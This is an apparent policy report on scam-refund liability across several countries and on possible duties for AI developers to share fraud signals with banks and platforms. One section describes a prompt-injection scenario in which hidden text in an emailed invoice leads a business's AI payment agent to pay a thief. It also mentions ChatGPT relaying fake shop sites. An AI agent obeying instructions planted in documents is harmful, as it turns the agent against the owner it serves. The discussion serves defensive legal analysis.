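Once the duties applied to a company, an Australian victim would have to show that it had broken them. He would have a reasonable case if the social network had kept running the advert after other people reported it, or if the receiving bank had ignored payments from many unconnected men into one new account. If every company had taken reasonable steps, he would bear the whole loss.

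In the EU he would have no automatic refund, because the scammers posed as a dating service and not as his bank. Ecovis reads the agreed text as also making payment companies liable for authorised scams when their fraud prevention was inadequate, so he could try to prove that his bank's was. The platform's liability would not help him directly, because it is owed to a payment company that has refunded its customer. If his bank owed him nothing, the social network would have nothing to repay. The special duties on very large platforms to check adverts would not apply to an advert for an escort club, because they concern financial services.

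The EU text might do more to stop a scam payment than to refund it. The version that the Council of the EU (2026) published in April lets a receiving bank return money when it has objective reasons to suspect fraud, and requires it to do so in some cases where the evidence is stronger. A payment does not count as suspicious just because it is unusual, but banks may consider any relevant information available to them, which could include a warning from an AI developer.

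A warning would have to arrive early, though. The paying bank normally has to contact a customer whose payment looks fraudulent, but not for an instant transfer, which must reach the other account within ten seconds. That is enough time for the bank's software to check a warning it already holds, but not for anyone to investigate a new one. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, also points out that the law fixes the types of data companies can safely share and has no flexible way to update them as scams change.

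### Why British losses seem to have both risen and fallen

Two sets of British figures appear to contradict each other. Frontier estimates that the value of authorised payment scams was 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023. But UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* puts losses in 2025 at £576.4 million, up 19% on the year before, according to Payment Expert (2026). Tennant's *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* gives UK Finance's count as 248,070 cases.

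Frontier and UK Finance disagree mostly because they date scams differently. Frontier uses the day the victim sent the money, and UK Finance uses the day the bank closed the claim. If a man paid a scammer in March 2024 and his bank closed the claim in March 2025, Frontier would count his loss as coming before the rule, and UK Finance would count it in its 2025 total. UK Finance also includes payments abroad and by business customers, which Frontier's main figure leaves out.

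Frontier's method is better for judging the rule, since a bank could not have responded in March 2024 to a duty that began in October. But to compare the two periods fairly, Frontier counted only losses that victims reported within six months. In 2023 that captured about 80% of the money victims eventually reported losing. The other 20% must include many of the scams that take longest to recognise, which is a weakness when judging the rule's effect on romance scams.

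UK Finance itself objects that Frontier's approach under-reports romance and investment scams, both of which reached record losses in 2025. Frontier found that its data broadly matched UK Finance's once it counted claims by date and removed investment scams, but this does not show whether investment scams have become more or less common since the rule. UK Finance has presumably revised its total for 2024 losses upwards, because the 19% rise would be 28% if measured from its original figure of £450.7 million.

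Other measures support a real fall in the scams that people report quickly:

| Scams reported soon after the payment | April to December 2023 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | about 39,600 | about 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |

The number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly because of scams involving smaller sums, such as selling goods that never arrive. Scammers may also have asked some victims for several small payments instead of one large one.

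### What share of the money victims got back

Published refund rates for Britain range from 61% to 97%, mainly because each source counts different losses:

| Source | Losses counted | Share returned |
|---|---|---|
| UK Finance, 2025 | All authorised payment scams | 61% |
| UK Finance, 2025 | Those of personal customers only | 64% |
| Frontier Economics, 2025 | Confirmed scams sent as instant transfers, including many the rule does not cover | 65% |
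| Payment Systems Regulator, October 2024 to March 2026 | Claims that banks accepted as eligible | 88% |

Seers of Reuters reported that banks returned £354.3 million in 2025, which is the basis for the 61%. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) gives 97% for claims within the rule's scope. The 88% figure may be lower because the regulator's calculation includes money the banks did not have to repay, such as losses above the limit.

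Frontier's 65% is the best guide to what changed, because it can be compared with Frontier's figure of 54% from before the rule. The regulator's 88% covers only claims that banks had already accepted. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), customers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, and about 301,500 qualified. The 88% therefore excludes almost a third of claims, some of them because they were disputes with a genuine seller.

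How much victims get back still depends on their bank. Firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, though differences in record-keeping explain part of this range. Firms that had signed the old voluntary code refunded between 48% and 94%, and the rest between 21% and 45%. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because it thought the customer had been careless, while others rejected none for that reason.

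The £85,000 limit made little difference overall. More than 99% of eligible claims were below it, and more than 95% of the eligible money fell within it. The limit can still be ruinous for the few people who lose more, because some banks repay nothing above it.

### How much of the fall the rule caused

The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier had no unaffected banks to compare them with. Its strongest evidence is that the banks with the most to lose from the rule changed the most. Before October 2024, a bank that received stolen money generally paid nothing towards the refund. The five banks that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that ratio by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all.

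Some of this improvement might have happened without the new law. A bank with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have had a better 2025 anyway, and firms with weak controls had more room to improve. But the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much scam money for their size as the best, a gap too large to blame on one unlucky year.

Interviews also suggest that the refund rule prompted firms to do more to prevent fraud. One payment company that had not signed the voluntary code told Frontier that the prospect of having to refund customers led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then introduced new detection software, holds on risky payments and closer checks on incoming money, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that already refunded customers mostly said the rule sped up work they had planned.

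These results support splitting the loss between the two banks, as American consumer advocates have proposed. British banks told Frontier that the new liability gave them a reason to check the accounts that receive the money.

Frontier's estimate that the rule prevented £73 million a year in losses assumes that scams would otherwise have stayed at their 2023 level. Frontier thinks they would probably have grown because of online payments and AI, in which case the rule prevented more. But banks had also been expanding a service that checks whether an account's name matches the intended recipient. This may have prevented some scams by itself, so the estimate could also be too high.

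### Where the scams may have moved

Scammers can avoid the rule by asking for money through a route it does not cover. Losses on payments abroad stayed fairly level from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That timing suggests that some scammers switched. The consumer group Which? points to a sharp increase in scams using transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the compulsory scheme also leaves out.

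Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose more, from about £59 million to £153 million, but this is weaker evidence against the rule. These payments had been rising steadily since the spring of 2023, well before banks had to refund anyone, and the estimate scales up answers from 13 firms. Frontier's main data already include many of them, so the £73 million fall is mostly net of the growth in crypto scams.

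Frontier compares the fall with what payment companies spent on prevention, claims and paperwork, an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, and finds a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. In an alternative calculation, it adds £18 million for slower scams, which it assumes fell at the same rate, and subtracts the whole £39 million rise in losses on payments abroad. The result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million.

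In money alone, the rule may therefore have done little more than break even in its first year. This calculation leaves out the distress avoided by preventing scams and the inconvenience of blocked payments, and it doesn't show who gained. The whole £73 million reduction went to customers, because banks repaid a larger share of a smaller total and so paid about as much in refunds as before.

### Whether refunds made customers careless

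The British figures give little sign that customers became reckless once they expected refunds. Banks rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and that share fell to 2% in early 2026. They rejected 0.2% because the customer had invented the scam.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because rejections depend on what a bank can prove. Banks told Frontier that the test of customer care was hard to use even when they doubted that someone had been careful. A few also suspected that false claims had increased but lacked the evidence to refuse them.

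In a January 2025 survey, three months after the rule began, only 24% of customers were aware of it, and only about half of victims asked for their money back. People are unlikely to take more risks because of a protection they haven't heard of. If awareness grows, it will be easier to test whether refunds encourage carelessness.

### What is too new to judge

The rule's effect on long-running romance and investment scams remains unknown. Victims must report a scam within 13 months, and Frontier's data covered only the rule's first 12 months, so it could not show how many would miss the deadline. Refundee, a firm that helps victims claim, found an average delay of 18 months in 594 investment fraud cases. Its clients may be slower to report than most, but if many victims take that long, the rule will exclude some of the people who lose most.

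Frontier also found no clear evidence that the costs had driven payment companies out of the market. But the burden was uneven. Extra refunds cost one firm 2.6% of its revenue, and smaller companies may take years to decide whether to leave, merge or turn away riskier customers.

British banks still bear the cost of scams, though many scams begin elsewhere. The Payment Systems Regulator says it will publish new data at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use. These figures may strengthen the banks' case for making platforms contribute, but they will not show how a platform would behave if it had to pay. Australia's duties and the EU's claim against platforms will be better tests, but neither has a track record yet. Singapore's framework has run for two years, but it covers too little to show what would happen if a country made telecoms companies pay for romance scams.

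### When the scammer fools the customer's AI agent

All four regimes assume that a person is deceived or has their login details stolen. An AI agent that can make payments creates another possibility. In RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (December 2026), Arzu Abbasova gives the example of a very small business that lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A scammer emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent obeys. This trick is called prompt injection. The owner has not clicked on anything or approved the specific payment.

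British law gives the business two possible ways to recover the money, but neither clearly applies. Banks must refund unauthorised payments, but customers can consent to payments in advance, so the bank could argue that the owner authorised this one by letting the agent pay invoices. The rule on authorised scams covers very small businesses, but it applies only when scammers "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the scammer manipulated software.

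If the invoice was for £900, the business would probably recover all of it by the first route, between £800 and £900 by the second, and nothing if both failed. Abbasova argues that much depends on what the owner agreed to. Permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose whom to pay. On that reasoning, a payment to a stranger's account would fall outside the narrower permission, and the bank would have to treat it as unauthorised. But the bank may have received only a valid instruction, with no way to know the owner's limits.

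The other regimes leave similar doubts. The EU text treats a transaction as unauthorised if a fraudster initiates or changes it, and the business could argue that the fraudster did so through the hidden text. Singapore's framework would probably not apply, because nobody entered login details on a fake website. Australia's definition of a scam includes indirect attempts to deceive a consumer. This might cover deceiving the consumer's agent, but a court or regulator would have to decide.

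An AI model can also lead a customer to a scammer without making the payment itself. In June 2026, a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT's answers to shoppers included fake copies of the shoe shop Russell & Bromley's website. A British customer who paid one of these fake shops by bank transfer would have an ordinary refund claim, because a person was deceived. The customer's bank and the scammer's bank would share the cost, and OpenAI would owe nothing under the rule.

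The case for involving the developer is stronger when its agent makes the payment. In Date Bait, ChatGPT translated accurately for customers who wanted to commit fraud. In the invoice example, an honest customer gives the agent a task, and the agent pays a thief because it cannot distinguish the customer's instructions from those hidden in a document. The developer may be able to reduce that weakness, or require the customer's approval whenever a supplier's bank details change. None of the four regimes gives the business or its bank a claim against the developer, so they would have to rely on their contracts or on general law.

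## What an information-sharing duty on AI developers could require

A government could require AI developers to share what they know about scams in progress without changing the rules on scam refunds. No government appears to have done so yet. Current proposals for AI developers to share information mostly concern cyberattacks, so lawmakers would have to decide when a fraud duty starts, who receives the information and what happens when a company gets it wrong.

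### What current proposals cover

In many industries, companies exchange warnings about security threats through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said talks were continuing but gave no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials were still considering several designs.

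The government has since focused on cyberattacks. In July it announced a group in which AI developers and essential services share information about security vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). On 12 November a presidential task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but adopted no rule (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

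One of the more detailed designs for an AI-ISAC would leave out most of the companies whose services a scheme like Date Bait uses. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a body of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), data centre operators and national security agencies to protect AI systems from attacks such as tampering with training data. If OpenAI had sent its findings on Date Bait there, they would have reached the FBI, but not Telegram or any bank.

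*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks the needs of AI security with help from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, and places information sharing second in importance. It suggests creating an AI-ISAC or something similar. Such a body could in principle cover fraud, because the paper lists the misuse of AI models among the threats that companies should tackle together.

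Australia has the clearest legal route for bringing AI developers into a scam code, because the minister can designate more industries under its scam law. In May 2026 the government designated parts of the banking, telecoms and digital platform industries, and it expects most of their duties to start on 31 March 2027, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The draft codes the Australian Treasury consulted on include none for AI developers. DECA (2026), which represents Australian digital asset companies, supports the law's aims but warns against designating industries too early, an argument AI developers could also make.

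### When the duty starts

A duty could start when a developer suspects fraud, bans an account for it, or learns that a particular person is about to lose money.

US banks have to report suspicious activity. No large AI developer has asked for the same rule, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts only precisely defined duties. Requiring reports based on suspicion would also work poorly for a company whose software may flag ten innocent users for every scammer.

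Requiring developers to share information only after they ban an account is closer to what they already do, and Canada's new fraud exchange also limits sharing to confirmed cases. But the developer chooses when to ban. Its investigators may leave accounts open for weeks while they trace the rest of the network, and victims keep paying during that time. The ban also alerts the scammers, who can switch to new Telegram and bank accounts before anyone looks up the old ones. A law could reduce both problems by counting the deadline for sharing from when a human reviewer concludes that an account belongs to a scammer, even if the developer hasn't banned it yet.

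A reporting duty triggered by knowledge of a particular victim would most closely resemble a therapist's duty to warn. It would have covered Date Bait, where the scammers' daily reports identified the men they targeted, but many investigations will not turn up such records. Knowing of a particular victim therefore makes more sense as a reason to report faster than as the only reason to report.

### Who receives the information

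Police can make arrests, but they can rarely stop a payment within hours of receiving a report. A public anti-scam centre might stop it in time, if banks answer its calls at once. An Aspen Institute task force suggested exploring such a centre for the United States, modelled on those in Britain, Australia and Singapore, according to Axios' *New playbook to fight scams calls for government crackdown* (2025).

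The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, argues that government-run clearing houses for cyber threats fail to deliver timely and useful information, and it opposes the one a 2026 executive order proposed for AI. The objection is serious for scams, because an hour's delay can matter. A scam centre could help outsiders judge its speed by publishing how long its warnings take to reach a bank.

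Sending signals straight to the companies concerned avoids that delay, and the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* asks other industries to join its signatories in expanding this kind of sharing. But a developer's investigator in San Francisco may know nobody at a small Indonesian bank, so the developer would still need an exchange or a public centre for cases where it has no direct contact.

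The developer could also warn the victim, though he might not believe it. OpenAI found that in the "False Witness" scam, fraudsters linked to a copy of the FBI's complaint website told people who had already lost money that the International Criminal Court was supervising their case. A message from an AI company saying that a man's girlfriend is a fraud would look much like another scam. The Poipet scammers also told their targets to keep the conversations secret. A call from the man's own bank, on a number he can check, would be more likely to convince him.

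### What the developer sends

Gekker and colleagues advise any information-sharing body to define which information it covers, give participants different levels of access and restrict how they use the information. For fraud, this could mean that every member receives the addresses of fake sites, while a messaging service receives only usernames on its own service and a bank only accounts it holds. Conversations would go to the police under a warrant, as OpenAI's policy already requires.

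An account number alone may not be enough, since payment companies in Lantern's trial found signals most useful when they came with a date and amount. A developer could add the type of scam and the size of the next demand. In Date Bait, the "kill" value in the daily reports would have given a bank much of the context it needed without disclosing any of the man's sexual conversations. The rules should also stop a bank from using the warning against the victim, for example by closing his account because he looks like a risky customer.

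Congress would have to write an exception to the Stored Communications Act for an information-sharing duty, because the Act probably restricts sharing an account number that a scammer typed into ChatGPT.

### How quickly it must act

US banks generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity, which is longer than California or New York allows for reporting serious AI incidents. The Frontier Model Forum fears that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, while Gekker and colleagues put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness.

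A law could provide for both speed and detail by requiring two messages. The developer would send only the signals within 24 hours of reaching its conclusion, then a fuller account, with any corrections, within 30 days. A warning that takes a day would come too late to stop an instant payment already under way, but in a scam like Date Bait, where each demand was larger than the last, it may still prevent the largest payment.

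### Protection for honest mistakes

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets American companies exchange technical signs of cyberattacks with one another and with the government, and shields them from some lawsuits for doing so. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the planned AI-ISAC would depend on this law. The law is due to expire on 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

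The Act would probably not protect a developer that sent a bank a romance scammer's account number, because the scam involved no hacking. The Aspen task force therefore wants similar protection for information about how scams target individuals.

The law expired for a time in September 2025, and experts predicted that sharing would stop. Some companies said they would continue and others declined to say, according to FDD (2026), another Washington think tank. This suggests that legal protection affects some companies' decisions and makes little difference to others, but it doesn't show how much sharing fell.

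Banerjee and Aarne also want explicit protection from competition law, because developers that compare attacks on their models may reveal commercial secrets. The Internet Governance Project calls such legal obstacles a myth. Its view is more convincing for fraud signals, where a lawsuit from a wrongly accused customer is a more realistic danger than one under competition law.

A safe harbour could cover a developer only if a person had checked the evidence and the developer had sent only information on the permitted list and corrected its errors promptly. It should not cover a developer that stays silent, or a recipient that closes an account without looking at its own evidence.

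### Remedies for the innocent and penalties for silence

A person wrongly named in a shared signal could complain to each company in turn, roughly as happens now, or make one appeal that binds them all. BSR's criticism of Lantern suggests that a single appeal would be better. Each signal could carry a reference number, so that if the sender withdraws it, every recipient gets the correction. The companies would also have to tell people that they had been named, though perhaps a month later, to avoid alerting real scammers.

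Since a safe harbour removes the right to sue, a fund could compensate people harmed by a signal. If an exchange passed on 50,000 account signals a year and 1% were wrong, paying $1,000 to each of those 500 people would cost $500,000, or $10 a signal. Charging senders the $10 would also discourage them from uploading names in bulk.

Companies prefer no penalty for failing to share information. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) instead wants corporate accountability and swift regulation, and it sued Meta over scam adverts in April 2026. Fines could match those in California's AI safety law, which Stelling and colleagues note allows up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own published safety framework. Australia's scam law allows fines of more than A$50 million. Legislators could also let victims sue, but victims would find causation as hard to prove as in a negligence claim.

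A breach would be easiest to prove if the developer's staff had concluded that an account belonged to a scammer but shared nothing about it. A regulator could establish this from the company's records, without having to decide what its software should have detected.

### Three model duties

A lawmaker could combine these choices in many ways. The three rules below are illustrations, not bills before any parliament.

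Under a voluntary scheme with a safe harbour, an AI developer may send permitted signals about suspected fraud to any member of an approved exchange. The developer is not liable to the suspected user if a person checked the evidence first and the developer corrects its mistakes. The safe harbour does not protect a developer that sends nothing.

Under a duty to pass on signals after a confirmed ban, a developer that bans an account for fraud after human review must send the permitted signals within 24 hours to each company whose service the scammer used. If it can't reach a company, it must send them to an approved exchange instead. Each recipient checks its own records before acting and replies within seven days. The safe harbour also applies to this duty. A regulator can fine a developer that repeatedly fails to send signals.

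Under a duty to report to a public body, a developer must report confirmed fraud to a national anti-scam centre within 30 days, or within 24 hours if its staff know that scammers are about to defraud an identifiable person. The centre alerts banks, platforms and foreign authorities and decides who should warn the victim. The safe harbour and the fines are the same.

### Date Bait under each duty

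OpenAI has not published when it found the Date Bait network or when it banned the accounts, so the timetable below is invented. Suppose a man in Jakarta pays $30 on day 1, $70 on day 5, $180 on day 10 and $1,220 on day 16. On day 7, OpenAI's staff read a report that names him and conclude that it describes a scam. They ban the accounts on day 12.

| | Voluntary scheme | Duty after a ban | Report to a public body |
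|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI sends | Whatever it chooses from the permitted list | Telegram usernames, tracking link, promo code, addresses of the fake sites and any receiving accounts | The same, plus the man's identity and the next demand |
| To whom | Any member of the exchange | The social network, Telegram, and the banks and wallets | A US centre, which alerts its Indonesian counterpart |
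| When | Any day from day 7, or never | By day 13 | By day 8 |
| Payments it might stop | Up to $1,400, or nothing | $1,220 | $1,400 if a bank acts before day 10, nothing if it acts after day 16 |

OpenAI's account of the case mentions the tracking link, the promo code, the names of the fake sites and the reports on victims. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI also held Telegram usernames and the numbers of the receiving accounts, because the scammers drafted payment demands in ChatGPT, but they may have added the account numbers later.

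A duty that applies only after a ban has a weakness that the table does not show. The ban on day 12 warns the scammers, who could give the man a new account number for the last payment, so freezing the old account would not stop it. If the deadline had run from the staff's conclusion on day 7, the signals would have gone out by day 8, before the ban warned the scammers. The bank might then have stopped the $180 payment as well.

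The report to a public body would still be useful after the scammers changed accounts, because it names the man, and his own bank can question him wherever he sends the money. Sharing the account number can also protect people whom OpenAI never identified, because a bank that freezes the account stops everyone's payments into it. Sending both would give the best protection in this example, and a lawmaker could require that by combining the two duties.

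None of the three would have recovered the first $100. The man had paid it before OpenAI knew about him.

### Too many reports and too few investigations

Fines for missing scammers encourage companies to report too much. Suppose that a report costs $100 to file, the fine for missing a scammer is $1 million, and the regulator discovers one omission in ten. Missing a scammer then costs $100,000 on average, so a company would save money by reporting any account with more than a 0.1% chance of belonging to a scammer. Of 1,000 accounts at that threshold, 999 would be innocent.

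The duty to report after a ban discourages over-reporting a little, because a developer has to lose the customer before it reports, but the effect is weak for free accounts. Fining only repeated failures to report confirmed cases would help more, because sending unchecked names would not reduce a developer's risk of a fine. The voluntary scheme creates no pressure to over-report, though companies might still upload signals in bulk to look cooperative.

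Both compulsory duties could also make a developer reluctant to look for scams, because they would apply only once it had confirmed one. Congress could order developers to search every conversation, but that would invite constitutional challenges and expose everyone's chats to inspection.

A narrower duty could require developers to check any credible lead from an approved exchange and reply within a few days. OpenAI began its Poipet investigation after receiving a lead from WhatsApp. A defendant might still argue that the company was searching on the government's behalf, but the search would cover a few suspected accounts instead of every user's. Finding scams that nobody else had noticed would still depend on the developer's willingness to look.

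### Small developers and models that nobody watches

Developers would need weekend staff to meet a 24-hour deadline. If that took five people at $100,000 each, the annual cost of $500,000 would be 25% of revenue for a developer earning $2 million, but 0.05% for one earning $1 billion. Size thresholds, like those considered for Australia's draft rules for digital platforms, could spare small firms. The Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* discusses thresholds of 200,000 average monthly users in Australia and $1 billion in global revenue.

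If small developers were exempt, scammers would know which services to use. A compromise would give small developers more time for routine signals but keep the 24-hour limit when their staff know of a particular victim. Such cases should be rare enough for a small company to manage.

No version of the duty would cover an open-weight model that a scammer runs on their own computer. A law could apply to businesses that host such models for customers, but a group with its own hardware could avoid using them.

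An effective information-sharing duty might push scammers to AI models that nobody monitors. Losing the bank account that holds the week's takings is much worse than losing a ChatGPT account, so scammers would have a stronger reason to move than today's bans give them. Those who moved would still need a messaging service and a bank account, so duties on the companies that provide them would remain necessary.

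### Requests that cross borders

A US anti-scam centre might give the Date Bait scam low priority, since its targets were in Indonesia. Indonesia opened its own Anti-Scam Centre in 2024, and OpenAI could report the scam there directly if the law let it choose the centre nearest the victim. If every country instead wrote its own duty, a developer might have to send the same facts to 30 authorities, each in a different format.

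Foreign governments could also misuse the system. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who described filing abusive reports against dissidents' social media accounts and forging documents. Foreign officials could submit a dissident's bank account to an exchange as a scam signal, or ask a developer for the person's chats by claiming to investigate fraud. The law would have to let developers refuse foreign requests that came without evidence. An exchange would also have to check signals from police forces it had no reason to trust, and each check would leave a bank less time to stop the payment.
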